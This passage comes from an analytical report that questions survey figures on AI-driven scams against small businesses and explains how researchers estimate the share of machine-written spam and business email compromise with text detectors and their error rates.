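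The answer bands may be partly to blame. The lowest was "Less than $250,000", so a firm that lost $800 gave the same answer as one that lost $240,000. The other three bands all began at $250,000 or higher. Someone picking a band at random would choose one of those three 75% of the time, close to the 71% of respondents who did so among those who chose a band. The choices weren't purely random, since only 9% of victims picked the top band, but many respondents may have taken the middle of the scale as a hint about what a normal breach costs.

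The 42% of victims who blamed a malicious insider are also hard to explain. If they were right, an employee or contractor turned against about a third of all the firms surveyed in a single year. A worker who clicks a bad link is not malicious, and the answer option included the word "malicious", so a large number of victims would have had to misread it or suspect their colleagues. Eleven percent of respondents worked alone and had no employees to suspect.

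The answers about scams don't fit the breach rate either. More firms reported a breach (81%) than reported being the target of a scam by text, email, voicemail or call (79%). Nearly every business with an email address receives fraudulent messages, so one would expect the second figure to be close to 100% and the first to be far lower. In 2024 the Center asked only about being a "victim" of such a scam and got 76%. Adding "target" in 2025 should have raised the figure a great deal, but it rose by three points. Respondents seem not to have distinguished between receiving a scam and falling for one, although one business leader, whom the Center quotes, did: "I didn't fall for it. I called the company directly."

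That comment is one of several about scams in the report. The others describe a caller who claimed to be from the tax authority, callers who posed as police with a warrant, an email that seemed to come from a trusted source, and a fake customer who wanted account information. None mentions AI. The remarks that mention AI are about whether to trust AI products. The scam comments describe schemes that criminals ran long before chatbots, but they are only weak evidence because the Center chose which comments to print.

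A related survey gives more reason to be careful with panels. In August 2025 the Identity Theft Resource Center (2025) asked two groups of consumers whether they had seriously considered self-harm because of identity theft, fraud or a scam. Among victims who had contacted the Center for help, 14.4% said yes, compared with 67.8% of general consumers who described themselves as victims. The Center attributes the difference to its clients having sought help while the others faced the crisis alone.

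That may explain some of the difference, but it can't easily explain the change since 2024, when only 5% of general consumers ticked "suicidal" in a list of feelings. The Center had since replaced the list with a direct yes-or-no question, and people who hurry through a survey often answer yes whatever the question. The new format is a much likelier explanation than a real thirteenfold increase in one year. The business survey also relied on strangers SurveyMonkey had picked that same month, and it has no comparison group that could reveal a similar problem.

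In the consumer survey, many victims in both groups believed that AI had played a significant part in the crimes against them, and the belief was stronger among the general consumers than among people who had sought help. The Center calls this a belief and a perception, while the business report lists the same kind of answer as a root cause.

### How many victims would have to be wrong

The Center did not ask respondents how they knew an attacker had used AI. About three-quarters of them had no IT role: 40% were owners or partners, and most of the rest were non-technical executives or managers.

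Few victims ticked "unknown" as the cause. At least 24% did not tick it even though they said they had trouble understanding the incident. The answers would be more credible if the form had asked for evidence, such as a recording of the call, a bank's finding or an investigator's report.

The formula for misreporting shows what the 41.3% would imply if AI scams were still fairly rare. Suppose AI played a part in the scams against 100 of every 1,000 victims, and 90 of those 100 said so. Since 413 of the 1,000 reported AI, the other 323 must be among the 900 victims whose attackers did not use it. About 36% of those 900 would then have wrongly blamed AI, and nearly four-fifths of everyone who ticked the box would be mistaken.

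An error rate of 36% is less absurd here than it would be for a question such as how many people the firm employs, because the respondents could not observe the correct answer and were choosing from a short list in which AI stood out.

As the earlier calculations showed, a true share far above 41% could also produce the survey's result if victims often failed to recognise AI. But the rest of the questionnaire suggests that respondents were more likely to blame AI wrongly than to miss it. People who overstated costs or blamed insiders on little evidence would probably be quick to blame AI too. This is a judgement about how these respondents answered, and it doesn't make 10% a good estimate of the true share.

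### The reported fall in multi-factor authentication

The Identity Theft Resource Center reports that the share of surveyed firms requiring multi-factor authentication (MFA), a login that needs a second proof besides the password, fell from 33.6% in 2024 to 27.2% in 2025. The Center treats this as a sign that firms are neglecting basic protection while they worry about AI. Both figures come from one item in a list of security measures, "2FA/MFA Required for Internal System Access".

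In 2024 and 2025 the Center asked the same question, "Do you currently utilize any of the following solutions", followed by eight possible answers. The answers add up to 99% in each year, so it seems that each person could pick only one, although a firm that takes security seriously would use several of the solutions. In 2023 the answers to a nearly identical question add up to 186%, which means that people could then pick several.

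If respondents could choose only one measure, 27.2% is the share who picked internal MFA over the others. A company that required MFA for both internal systems and external accounts would then count under only one. In that case, the true share of firms with internal MFA could be much higher than 27%, and it could have risen while this figure fell.

The changes in the other answers make a collapse less likely. From 2024 to 2025, MFA for external accounts fell from 25% to 23%, while MFA through an app rose from 12% to 13%. Passkeys, which replace the password with a credential stored on the user's device, rose from 5% to 10%. The four answers total 76% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. With samples of 461 and 662 people, a three-point difference could easily arise by chance even if the samples were random.

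The Identity Theft Resource Center acknowledges that passkeys explain some of the decline, but argues that the drop of about nine points in internal and external MFA, together with lower spending on new security tools, far exceeds the growth in passkeys. This argument treats the percentages as the share of firms using each method. Respondents could choose only one answer, however, so a gain for one answer has to come from the others. The 2023 figure of 27% for internal MFA isn't comparable, because respondents could then give several answers.

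CPA Practice Advisor repeated the "alarming decline" as a fact about companies. The accompanying advice to turn on multi-factor authentication doesn't depend on whether the decline is real.

### Beliefs about AI

The survey is more reliable on what people think, because a business owner can answer such questions without knowing anything about the tools criminals use. Asked how far AI threats such as voice cloning, deepfakes and sophisticated phishing emails were influencing their security plans, 51% of respondents chose "very influential", 29% "influential" and 12% "somewhat influential", while 8% reported no influence. The question listed the threats before asking about their influence, and the sample has the same faults as before, so the combined 80% for the top two answers shouldn't be applied to all small businesses. But concern about AI was clearly widespread in this group.

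The worry doesn't seem to extend to AI products in general. About 65% said they would trust an AI-powered security system "a great deal" or "a lot" to protect their company. When asked who should be mainly responsible for preventing AI-driven identity fraud, 35% chose individual consumers, 31% chose the technology companies that make the tools, and only 4% chose government and law enforcement.

The share of respondents who felt "very prepared" for a cyberattack or a data breach also fell, from 56.5% in 2024 to 38.4% in 2025. The Center attributes this largely to AI and other new threats, but it didn't ask why people felt less prepared. The sample had also changed, with firms of five or fewer people, which rarely have IT staff, growing from 18% of respondents to 24%. That shift alone is too small to explain an 18-point fall, and growing worry about AI may well be part of the reason.

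The same method could produce a survey with fewer faults. The Center publishes its full questions and answers, which many organisations that issue such figures do not, so readers can see the problems. To measure AI's role better, the survey would mainly need to bring back the options for phishing, scams and business email compromise, ask victims how they knew AI was involved, and give results by firm size.

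The Center hasn't yet repeated the AI question for businesses. The Identity Theft Resource Center (2026) published its latest consumer report on 28 October 2026 but had not published a new business edition by early December. The 41% figure dates from August 2025, and without an earlier or later figure, we can't tell whether AI's reported share is rising.

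## Why surveys of small businesses disagree

Three other sponsors have published figures for AI scams on businesses, ranging from about 10% to 46%. A 2024 press release from the American insurer Nationwide, *One quarter of small business owners have been targeted by AI-driven scams*, reports that roughly a quarter of small-business owners said a scam using generative AI had targeted them in the past year. Marshall's *Study* (2024) reports that just over 10% of executives told the website Business.com that their companies had faced deepfake fraud. The security company VikingCloud got the highest figure, 46% for AI-generated phishing, according to CIO Influence's *Cyberattacks Overtake Inflation and Recession Concerns as the #1 Threat to SMBs*.

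Four more surveys cover related topics. The security company ESET (2026) asked firms about incidents and worries. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI fraud fears rise as payment scams hit finance teams*, describes a survey by Yooz, which sells invoice-processing software. The National Cybersecurity Alliance produced its *2026 Small Business Cybersecurity Awareness & Practices Survey* (2026) with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is the only one of the seven surveys whose sponsor reports using a random sample.

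| Survey | Who answered | Firm size | What the sponsor asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business.com, in Marshall, June 2024 | 244 senior executives; recruitment not given | Not given | Successful or attempted deepfake fraud | Over 10% |
| Nationwide, September 2024 | US small-business owners; number and recruitment not given | Limit not given | Being targeted by a generative-AI scam in the past year | About 25% |
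| DSIT, August to December 2025 | 2,112 UK businesses; random sample | At least 1 employee; 97% of such firms have under 50 | Breaches and attacks of any kind in the past 12 months | 38% phishing, 12% impersonation, 3% fraud |
| ESET, February 2026 | 4,400 IT and security staff in 13 countries; recruitment not given | 25 to 1,000 computers and other devices | Security incidents in the past 12 months | 45% |
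| VikingCloud, in CIO Influence, 2026 | North American owners and security leaders; number and recruitment not given | Limit not given | Incidents and attempts in the past 12 months | 46% AI-generated phishing, 29% deepfake schemes |
| National Cybersecurity Alliance and CISA, 2026 | 1,000 business leaders in 10 industries; recruitment not given | Limit not given | Security record | Over half could not confirm a clean one |
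| Yooz, in Lagonsin, August 2026 | 750 US finance staff; recruitment not given | Not given | Payment fraud attempts in the past two years | 70% had one or could not rule one out |

DSIT publishes its full questionnaire. For the other surveys, the table paraphrases how the sponsor or a reporter described the question, and "not given" means the announcement or news report left out that detail.

### Random samples and volunteers

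In a random sample, the researchers choose the firms. Ipsos, the research company that conducts the British survey, drew names from a commercial database of businesses and rang each one at least seven times unless it got an interview or a refusal, or learned that the firm wasn't eligible. Such a sample can include owners who have never thought about cybercrime. An opt-in online panel, like the one behind the 41% figure, misses owners who never sign up to answer surveys. Commercial surveys commonly use such panels because they are quick and cheap, though the announcements in the table don't say whether these sponsors did.

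Online surveys can avoid relying on people who sign themselves up. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 9,397 American adults about scams through a standing panel whose members it recruits itself.

VikingCloud and DSIT both asked about ransomware, malicious software that locks a firm's files until the firm pays. In VikingCloud's survey, 26% of respondents reported an attack in the past 12 months, compared with 1% of businesses in DSIT's. Firm size can't explain the gap, because only 7% of British businesses with 250 or more employees reported ransomware. Differences between countries may explain some of it. The wording probably doesn't, since DSIT counts attempts as well as successful attacks, which would raise its figure. The most likely explanations are that VikingCloud surveyed unusual firms or that its respondents answered imprecisely. Either would also have affected the 46% for AI-generated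 phishing, because the same people answered both questions.

That 46% is higher than the 38% of British businesses that reported phishing of any kind, whoever or whatever wrote it.

Random sampling has weaknesses too. Ipsos used 29,240 business records to get 2,112 interviews, a response rate of 7%, or 13% after allowing for unusable and ineligible records. DSIT acknowledges in the survey's technical report that firms with serious incidents may be less willing to take part. It also notes that earlier research, mostly on consumers, found response rates to be a poor guide to bias. The published margin of error, at most 2.6 percentage points for all businesses, covers random sampling error but not bias from firms refusing to take part.

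### Targeted, fooled and harmed

The same survey can produce very different figures depending on what it counts. In the British survey, 43% of businesses had identified some breach or attack, including attempts that their defences stopped, and 38% had identified phishing. The share falls to 18% for phishing that counts as a crime, meaning that an employee engaged with the message or the sender targeted that firm specifically. Only 3% of businesses had suffered a fraud as a result of a breach or attack.

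Nationwide's 25% belongs at the top of this sequence, because it counts owners who said a scammer had targeted them. Araullo's headline, *Generative AI scams hit 25% of small businesses, Nationwide survey shows*, changes "targeted" to "hit", which many readers will take to mean that the scams worked. Carrier Management, another insurance publication, cites as evidence that the scams are working that 52% of owners admit to having been duped by deepfake images or videos. Nationwide says only that these owners were personally fooled in the past year, so someone who believed a fake clip of a politician would count, even if no scammer had contacted their business.

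Two of the results in the table also include people who didn't know the answer. Yooz's 70% combines organisations that had experienced a payment fraud attempt with those that "could not rule one out". Lagonsin reports that 63% of finance teams using AI had detected an attempt, compared with 30% of teams not using it. If those are shares of all the teams in each group, no more than 63% of respondents knew of an attempt, so at least seven percentage points of the 70% come from respondents who knew of none. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's "over half" is similarly ambiguous, since a leader may not confirm a clean record either because of a known breach or because nobody has checked.

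Estimates of loss differ just as much. Of the British firms that gave a cost for a fraud, half put it at £500 or less and nine in ten at £15,000 or less. In Yooz's survey, 39% of the incidents in which money was lost cost $50,000 or more. Both results could be right for the firms surveyed, since the British sample is mostly very small firms and companies with their own finance staff make larger payments, but neither result is specific to AI scams.

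### Firm size and the person who answers

Larger firms report more attacks. In the British survey, 42% of businesses with fewer than ten employees had identified a breach or attack, compared with 46% of those with 10 to 49, 65% of those with 50 to 249 and 69% of larger ones. The gap is much wider for impersonation, which 12% of all businesses identified, compared with 38% of medium-sized and 47% of large ones. Bigger companies have more people for a scammer to impersonate and better monitoring, and DSIT suspects that some small firms don't notice attacks.

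A survey with too many large firms will therefore overstate the risk to small ones unless its sponsor corrects for this. Ipsos deliberately interviewed extra medium-sized and large firms, then weighted the answers to match the real mix of British businesses. Of the 2,112 firms it interviewed, 1,026 (49%) had identified a breach or attack. After weighting, the figure was 43%.

The effect can be larger without weighting. If half the firms in the British sample had employed 50 or more people, as about half did in the Identity Theft Resource Center's survey, the measured rate of impersonation would have been about 25% instead of 12%, even though no firm's experience had changed.

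ESET's survey covers only firms with at least 25 devices, which leaves out most small shops and tradespeople. Reported incidents also varied with size, from 40% of firms with 25 to 99 devices to 57% of those with 500 to 1,000. ESET's 45% figure therefore doesn't represent firms with, say, six employees. The British survey fits them better, although it leaves out sole traders and firms with no IT or online presence.

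Answers also depend on the respondent's job. ESET surveyed security chiefs and IT staff, who can see what the filters catch. In a British interview for DSIT, someone at a large company said its systems blocked over 1,000 phishing attempts a week. The owner of a small firm usually sees only the messages that get through. Yooz surveyed accounts staff, who know about odd payment requests but may never hear of a stolen password.

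In British firms with fewer than ten employees, only 3% of respondents worked in IT, although Ipsos always asked for the person most responsible for cyber security. Across all businesses, 22% of respondents didn't know whether their firm had insurance against cyber attacks, which they could have looked up. Finding out what software a scammer used is much harder. In a follow-up survey of smaller firms, ESET found that many didn't understand basic security terms. A quarter of the executives in the Business.com survey said they had little or no familiarity with deepfakes, yet the 10% figure depends on their ability to recognise one.

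### Listing AI as an answer

On AI, the British survey asks only whether firms have adopted AI tools and whether they manage the risks. Ipsos tested a third question, apparently about using AI for defence, but dropped it because the answers were of limited use. The published list of attack types has ten named categories, including phishing, impersonation and ransomware, but none for AI, so the survey gives no estimate of AI's share of attacks.

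Security firms criticised the survey as soon as the results came out. Salivio (2026), in *UK cyber survey criticised over AI threat blindness*, quotes Merlin Gillespie of the security company Cybanetix, who objects that criminals use AI at every stage of an attack while the survey "barely mentions it". He is right that the survey can't show how much of the phishing involves AI, but adding an AI box to the list wouldn't fix that. In Ipsos's 44 longer interviews, most organisations weren't aware of any particular attack that had used AI, but they assumed that attackers were using it, for example to write phishing emails. Many of them would have ticked the box because of that assumption.

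Giving people a list of options can change their answers even on simpler subjects. When Ipsos asked British businesses by phone where they had looked for security advice, without suggesting answers, 4% mentioned a government or public-sector source. When it later read out the names of government campaigns and guides, 58% remembered at least one. The two questions aren't identical, and some people will have claimed to recognise a name they had never heard, but DSIT's explanation is that people often don't recall such things without a prompt. Respondents who answered the advice question online saw a list of possible answers, and DSIT warns that they tend to give a wider range of answers.

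When a survey asks an open question, respondents leave out some AI scams because they have forgotten them or don't think them worth mentioning. A prompt that mentions AI brings out those cases, but also some guesses. Recipients of a phishing email have almost no way of telling whether AI wrote it, so for phishing the guesses are likely to outnumber the scams that the prompt helped people remember.

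ESET offers a rare comparison between respondents' worries and recorded incidents. When asked to choose their most concerning threats from a list, 31% of its respondents picked AI-powered malware, more than picked any other threat. Yet ESET's records from the customers whose systems it monitors contain no incident in which generative AI played a significant role, and ESET calls the concern misplaced. That finding is narrow, because it mainly concerns malicious software that uses AI while it runs. In the same report, ESET says AI has made phishing messages more numerous and more convincing. Still, the comparison shows that the threat respondents pick most often needn't be the one causing the damage.

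### The period covered

Yooz asked about a two-year period, while Nationwide, VikingCloud, ESET and DSIT asked about one year. If fraudsters approached a fifth of firms, chosen at random each year, they would reach 36% over two years (1 − 0.8²). The increase would be smaller if they kept returning to the same firms. Some published results don't specify a period. Garwood (2025), in *More Than Half of Small Business Owners Report Fraud Amid Economic Strain*, reports that over 57% of owners in an online survey by the software company Abrigo "have experienced fraud", which could mean in the last month or at any time in 30 years of trading.

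People also misremember dates, and may report a frightening call from 15 months ago as if it happened this year. Survey researchers call this telescoping. Suppose scammers using cloned voices called 10 of 100 firms this year and a different 10 last year. If three of last year's targets report their call as this year's, the survey finds 13% instead of 10%. Some people will forget calls they received this year, which lowers the figure, but a call in the boss's voice is hard to forget.

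The usual remedy for misdating is to interview the same firms twice, a year apart, and discard anything they already reported the first time. None of the seven sponsors describes doing this. DSIT draws a new sample for each survey, so misdating may inflate its figures a little too.

### Careless answers and rare events

Some people who answer surveys for a reward click through without reading. Their answers barely change the estimate for a common experience, but for a rare one their false reports can outnumber the real ones. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 owners, 20 have had a call in a cloned voice. Another 100 tick yes or no at random, so about 50 of them report such a call. The survey result is then about 7% when the true rate is 2%, and about 70% of the reports are false. If 500 of the 1,000 had received a phishing email, the same 100 careless owners would leave the result at about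 50%. This is the same false-positive problem as before, but caused by inattention rather than a mistaken belief about AI. The surprisingly high self-harm figure in the Identity Theft Resource Center's consumer survey may be a real example.

The British survey has several protections against this. Interviewers conducted 96% of the business interviews by phone, and supervisors listened to at least a tenth of the calls. When a firm gave an unusually high or low cost for its size, the interviewer read it back and asked whether it was right. Ipsos checked the few online forms for people who rushed or gave the same answer to every question. It also replayed the recordings behind five suspicious figures and edited two firms' answers. These checks can catch slips and joke answers, but not sincere mistakes about AI.

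### What the sponsor sells

Nationwide sells cyber insurance, and in its release it advises insurance agents to encourage clients to buy it. VikingCloud sells security services, and it concludes in its release that small firms need expert partners. Such sponsors can get a result that helps them sell without inventing anything, because they choose which threats to list and which answers to put in the headline, and they can leave a survey unpublished if its results are unremarkable.

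Survey results don't always support the vendor's sales pitch. Yooz sells automation, and its survey does show heavily automated finance teams doing better than those that processed invoices mostly by hand: 30% of the fraud attempts they knew of ended in a loss, against 42%. But teams that mixed the two methods did best, at 22%. ESET could have used its respondents' fear of AI malware to sell protection against it, but it told them to worry instead about phishing, weak passwords and outdated software, although it sells protection against those too.

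Nationwide's release reports that 81% of owners expect a cyber attack to cost them less than $5,000, while Carrier Management's article on the same survey gives 65%. A reader with only those two accounts can't tell which number is right. Publishing the questionnaire and all the answers would let readers check.

### What these surveys can measure

Surveys like these are better evidence of what owners think and do than of how many small firms have encountered an AI scam, for which they are poor evidence. An owner knows whether she is worried and whether her staff need a code from a phone to log in. The most useful results come from asking similar samples the same question repeatedly, because a constant bias largely cancels out when the results are compared.

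The British survey has kept its main questions and sampling method nearly constant since 2023/2024. Over those two years, the share of businesses reporting phishing fell from 42% to 38%, and the share reporting impersonation fell from 17% to 12%. Interviewees nevertheless thought phishing had become easier for criminals and more frequent. The falling figures are evidence against a surge in the number of firms that scammers reach, though the count would also fall if firms failed to recognise better-disguised scams. The figures can't show whether the remaining scams rely more on AI.

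The share of British businesses requiring two-factor authentication rose from 40% to 47% in a year. The Identity Theft Resource Center reported a fall among American firms over roughly the same period.

Even a good survey can show a trend that doesn't last. Among British firms with 10 to 49 employees, the share that had assessed their cyber security risks went from 41% to 48% and back to 41% in successive surveys. Rewording a question is a bigger problem for comparisons over time. DSIT reworded its main question on breaches and attacks for 2023/2024 and now tells readers not to compare the results with earlier years.

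Commercial sponsors are often less strict. ESET says that confidence among its respondents rose from 48% in 2022 to 87% in 2026, but its chart shows 26% "very confident" and 49% "slightly confident", a total of 75%. It would be a worse mistake to read Business.com's 10% in 2024 and VikingCloud's 29% in 2026 as a near-tripling of deepfake fraud, because the two surveys asked different kinds of people different questions.

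Owners' worry is easier to track over time. In Nationwide's surveys, the share concerned about a cyber attack rose from 38% in June 2020 to 53% in 2022 and 69% in 2024. The rise began well before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't fully explain it. Respondents to the previous British survey were already worried about AI-powered impersonation, according to Slaughter and May's *Government publishes the 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey*.

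### A question that would give a better estimate

A sponsor who wanted to know AI's share of the scams that succeed would do best to leave AI out of the opening questions. The interview could run in this order:

1. Since a named date 12 months ago, has anyone tried to trick your firm into paying money or giving away a login? What happened the last time?
2. Did anyone at the firm reply, click, pay or hand over information, and how much money did you lose in the end?
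3. Do you know whether the scammer used AI for the message, the voice or anything else? The choices are "yes", "I suspect so", "no" and "don't know".
4. How do you know? The choices include a finding by the police, a bank or an investigator, a recording that an expert has examined, and the respondent's own impression.

The first two steps establish what happened before anyone mentions AI, so the respondent describes the event instead of looking for something that fits a label. The last two separate evidence that AI was used from suspicion that it was.

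Suppose 60 firms in such a survey lost money. Six have evidence that the scammer used AI, four have evidence that the scammer didn't, 20 suspect AI and 30 don't know. The share of victims scammed with AI is then between 10% and 93%. A survey with a single box for AI would probably have combined the six firms that had evidence with the 20 that suspected it and reported 43%, which looks far more precise but is less informative.

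A survey as large as the British one would find about 60 fraud victims, or 3% of 2,112 firms. Even if AI's share of those frauds could be observed perfectly, an estimate of 20% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. To narrow that margin, a sponsor would need to interview several times as many firms, or ask the same questions for several years and pool the answers. The British government is already conducting its next survey, according to DCMS's *Cyber security breaches survey* page for 2026/2027, and could add the last two steps for firms that report a fraud.

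The interviewer could also ask each firm for a copy of the scam message. Many firms will still have it, and researchers could then examine the text itself.

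## Detecting machine-written text in scam emails

Even with the original scam messages, researchers would have to judge from the wording alone whether a person or a chatbot wrote them.

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda Networks found a partial way round this. Almost nobody sent LLM-written email before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so if a detector labels an older email machine-written, it is almost certainly wrong. Researchers can therefore count how often it mislabels human writing. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* to estimate AI's share of spam and of business email compromise, including the 14% for business email compromise quoted earlier.

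### How Hao and colleagues made the estimate

Barracuda's filter supplied hundreds of thousands of real spam and business email compromise messages, dated February 2022 to April 2025. The researchers then worked in five steps:

1. They took the emails from before ChatGPT's release as a sample of human writing.
2. They had LLMs write a varied set of emails as a sample of machine writing.
3. They ran three detection methods on both samples. The old emails gave each detector's false-positive rate, and the LLM-written ones gave its sensitivity.
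4. They ran the same detectors on the emails sent after the release and followed the results over time.
5. They based their main estimate on the most precise detector, the one least often wrong when it labels an email machine-written.

All three detectors showed a steady rise in AI use after ChatGPT appeared. Using the most precise one, the researchers estimated that by April 2025 AI had written at least about 51% of the spam and about 14% of the business email compromise messages.

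The "at least" follows from the formula for misreporting. If a detector makes no false positives, the share it flags equals its sensitivity times the true share, so it can't exceed the true share. If such a detector had 80% sensitivity, flagging 51% of spam would mean AI wrote about 64% of it, and flagging 14% of business email compromise emails would mean AI wrote 17.5% of them.

Sampling error is small with this much mail, since even 10,000 randomly chosen emails would give a margin of error of about one percentage point. The estimate's accuracy depends far more on whether the error rates from step 3 still applied in 2025.

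Few other studies look at real attacks. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 studies of LLM-written phishing and labelled only one as research on messages "in the wild". Many of the others analyse emails the researchers generated themselves, which can show what an LLM can write but not how many criminals use one.

### Polished and reworded

According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, the flagged emails were more formal than the rest, with fewer grammatical mistakes and more sophisticated language, but were no more urgent. Hao and colleagues concluded that attackers mostly use LLMs to polish their emails and to write several versions of the same one. Hao told Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, that attackers mainly wanted to get past spam filters and remove errors.

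Barracuda also suggests that attackers are comparing different wordings to see which works best, as marketers do. Its evidence is that some flagged spam emails are near copies of one another with a few phrases changed. But spammers may simply be rewording emails to get past filters, many of which block repeated messages. To show that attackers test their wording, researchers would need to see them drop the versions that failed.

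Two companies could also report different AI shares for the same mail if only one of them removes duplicates. Suppose one spammer sends 1,000 identical emails that a person wrote, and another sends 1,000 different versions that an LLM has reworded. AI's share of the messages is 50%. If an analyst first deletes exact duplicates so that one big mailing doesn't dominate the results, only one of the human-written emails remains, and AI's share becomes 99.9%.

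A chatbot may only have corrected the English in some of this mail, so "generated" may overstate its role. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, more cautiously describes the 14% as messages that "showed signs of AI use".

### How the lower bound could be too high

The estimate is conservative only if people wrote scam emails in 2025 much as they did in 2022, which may not be true. Scammers copy one another, so a person may now reuse phrases that first came from a chatbot. Translation software has improved and produces the smooth, formal English that detectors associate with LLMs. Spam topics also change from year to year, and a detector may flag an unfamiliar sales pitch as machine-written.

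Any of these would raise the false-positive rate above what the researchers measured on the old mail. The table treats 51% and 14% as the shares of email a detector flagged. For each, it gives the smallest possible true share of AI-written email, assuming the detector missed none.

| False-positive rate in 2025 | Smallest true share of spam | Smallest true share of business email compromise |
|---|---|---|
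| 0% | 51% | 14% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 13.1% |
| 5% | 48.4% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 45.6% | 4.4% |
| 14% | 43.0% | 0% |

The spam estimate depends little on this assumption. Even if the detector wrongly flagged one in seven human-written emails, AI would still have written more than two-fifths of the spam. The estimate for business email compromise is more sensitive, because the same false-positive rate could account for the whole 14%.

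Two findings are some evidence against a large drift. The three detectors' results agreed in direction, and AI's share rose much faster in spam than in business email compromise. If business English in general had become more like a chatbot's, the change should appear in both kinds of mail. Neither finding is decisive, because all three detectors may react to the same feature, such as error-free formal prose, and spammers may have changed their habits more than other fraudsters.

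An error in the opposite direction is also possible, because a few spammers may have used earlier language models before November 2022. The researchers would have counted those emails as false positives, and correcting for them would lower the estimate.

### Mail the detectors never saw or could not read

Hao and colleagues could study only the mail that Barracuda's filter caught. If AI-written emails get past the filter more often than human-written ones, the study's estimates of AI's share are too low. For spam, the error is probably small. For example, if the filter caught 95% of human-written spam and 90% of AI-written spam, a 51% AI share of caught spam would mean about 52% of all spam sent. The error could be larger for business email compromise, which is harder to catch. With catch rates of 80% and 50%, a 14% AI share of the caught mail would mean about 21% of all such mail sent. These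 catch rates are invented, and finding the real ones would require field tests of filters.

Most of the recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken. A scammer who writes good English gains less from a chatbot than one who needs a convincing email in Danish or Japanese, so the figures may not apply to small firms elsewhere. The estimates also cover Barracuda's mail as a whole, not small businesses specifically.

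Many fraudulent emails contain little text. Business email compromise often opens with a single line asking whether the recipient is at their desk. Barracuda's *The email Turing Test* (2024), a blog post written while the company was building its detector, explains that email is hard to classify because it is often terse.

Short emails are harder to classify because each word adds only a little evidence. Suppose that each word in an email is, on average, 1.05 times as likely to come from an LLM as from a person, and that the words are independent. After 20 words, the odds have shifted by a factor of about 2.7 in favour of the LLM, which is too little to rule out a human author. After 200 words, the factor is about 17,000. Real words aren't independent, so the true gain is smaller, but a detector will still miss more AI use in one-line emails than in long sales pitches. That may explain part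 of the gap between 14% and 51%.

Some scam emails contain no text to analyse. KnowBe4, which sells email security and staff training, reports in its *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2026) that a gang it calls Tektite Vulture sends emails that consist of one large clickable picture. KnowBe4 thinks the gang does this to get past filters that read the wording, and the picture would get past an AI-text detector too.

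Attackers can also use AI in parts of an attack that a text detector doesn't check. Sublime Security's *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting* cites a campaign that Microsoft detected in August 2025, in which the attackers used an LLM to disguise a password-stealing attack on American organisations.

### How often detectors are wrong

Commercial and free detectors differ so much that the choice of tool can determine the result. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago working paper, compares three commercial products (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) with RoBERTa, a free open-source model, on human and AI text of many genres and lengths. The commercial detectors did better than RoBERTa, which wrongly flagged about 30% to 78% of the human-written text, depending on the conditions.

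These differences make the old mail in the Barracuda study important, because it shows how often a detector wrongly flags scam emails that people wrote.

Detectors miss more AI-written text when the writer disguises it with a humanizer, a program that rewrites AI text to make it look human. GPTZero missed about half or more of the humanized passages in most genres, while Pangram still caught most of them. If a detector misses half of AI-written scam emails and never flags human-written ones, a flagged share of 14% would mean a true share of 28%.

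That working paper didn't test scam emails, so its error rates shouldn't be applied to the Barracuda study, which measured its own. The paper's rates show the range in which an unpublished error rate might lie.

### When honest senders use AI too

Ordinary people also use chatbots to write or tidy their emails. Barracuda gives the example of someone doing business in a foreign language who wants to avoid embarrassing mistakes. In *How ChatGPT upended email*, Mimecast, another email security company, describes a detector it built to measure how much email is written with AI, whether or not it is malicious. Mimecast tested the detector on data that included 70,000 human-written emails and 17,000 machine-made ones, then applied it to a sample of general email and found a growing share of AI-written messages.

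As more people use AI to write legitimate email, AI-written text becomes a weaker sign of a scam. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 emails, of which 100 are malicious, and AI wrote half of the malicious ones and a fifth of the rest. A filter that identified AI-written email perfectly and blocked all of it would stop 50 malicious emails and 180 legitimate ones, so 78% of the blocked mail would be legitimate. It would also let through the 50 malicious emails that people wrote. Sublime Security also says that most AI-written email is benign. Chen and colleagues add that the features researchers associate with LLM phishing also appear in harmless messages and don't directly indicate an intent to deceive.

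Researchers who only want to know AI's share can't renew their sample of human writing, because nobody can be sure who wrote an email from 2026. Email from 2022 is reliably human, but it becomes more dated every year. A detector's false-positive rate on current human email is therefore becoming harder to check, while more messages mix human and machine writing.

Better models add to the problem. Sublime Security cites a mathematical result by Sadasivan and colleagues about the "total variation distance" between human and AI text. This is the largest possible difference between the probability that a human text falls in some set of texts and the probability that an AI text does. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so:

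sensitivity − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

If the distance between AI and human text is 0.9, a detector could catch 95% of AI text while wrongly flagging 5% of human text. If models come to write so much like people that the distance falls to 0.2, a detector with the same false alarm rate can catch at most 25% of AI text.

The left-hand side is also the divisor for recovering the true share from the reported share. When it is 0.9, an error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate changes the estimate by about one point. When it is 0.2, the same error changes the estimate by up to five points. Researchers can still estimate AI's share with a poor detector, but they need to know its error rates much more exactly, and they can no longer measure those rates on recent mail. Judging a whole campaign instead of a single email would help, since it gives the detector more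 text.

### The figures security firms publish

Security companies have published figures both higher and lower than those of Hao and colleagues, some of them more recent. The figures are calculated from different totals and use different definitions of what counts as AI.

| Source | Figure | Base | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | At least 51% | Spam that Barracuda caught, April 2025 | Text that a tested detector flags |
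| Hao and colleagues | At least 14% | Business email compromise that Barracuda caught, April 2025 | Text that a tested detector flags |
| KnowBe4, 2025 | 82.6% | Phishing emails it analysed, September 2024 to February 2025 | "Some use of AI" |
| KnowBe4, 2026 | 85.8% | Phishing attacks it saw in about the six months before April 2026 | "AI driven" |
| Hoxhunt, 2026 | 1–4%, then 56% in December 2025 and 40% in January 2026 | Threats that employees reported | "AI-generated" phishing |
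| SlashNext, 2023 | Up 1,265% | Number of malicious phishing emails | No share of AI |

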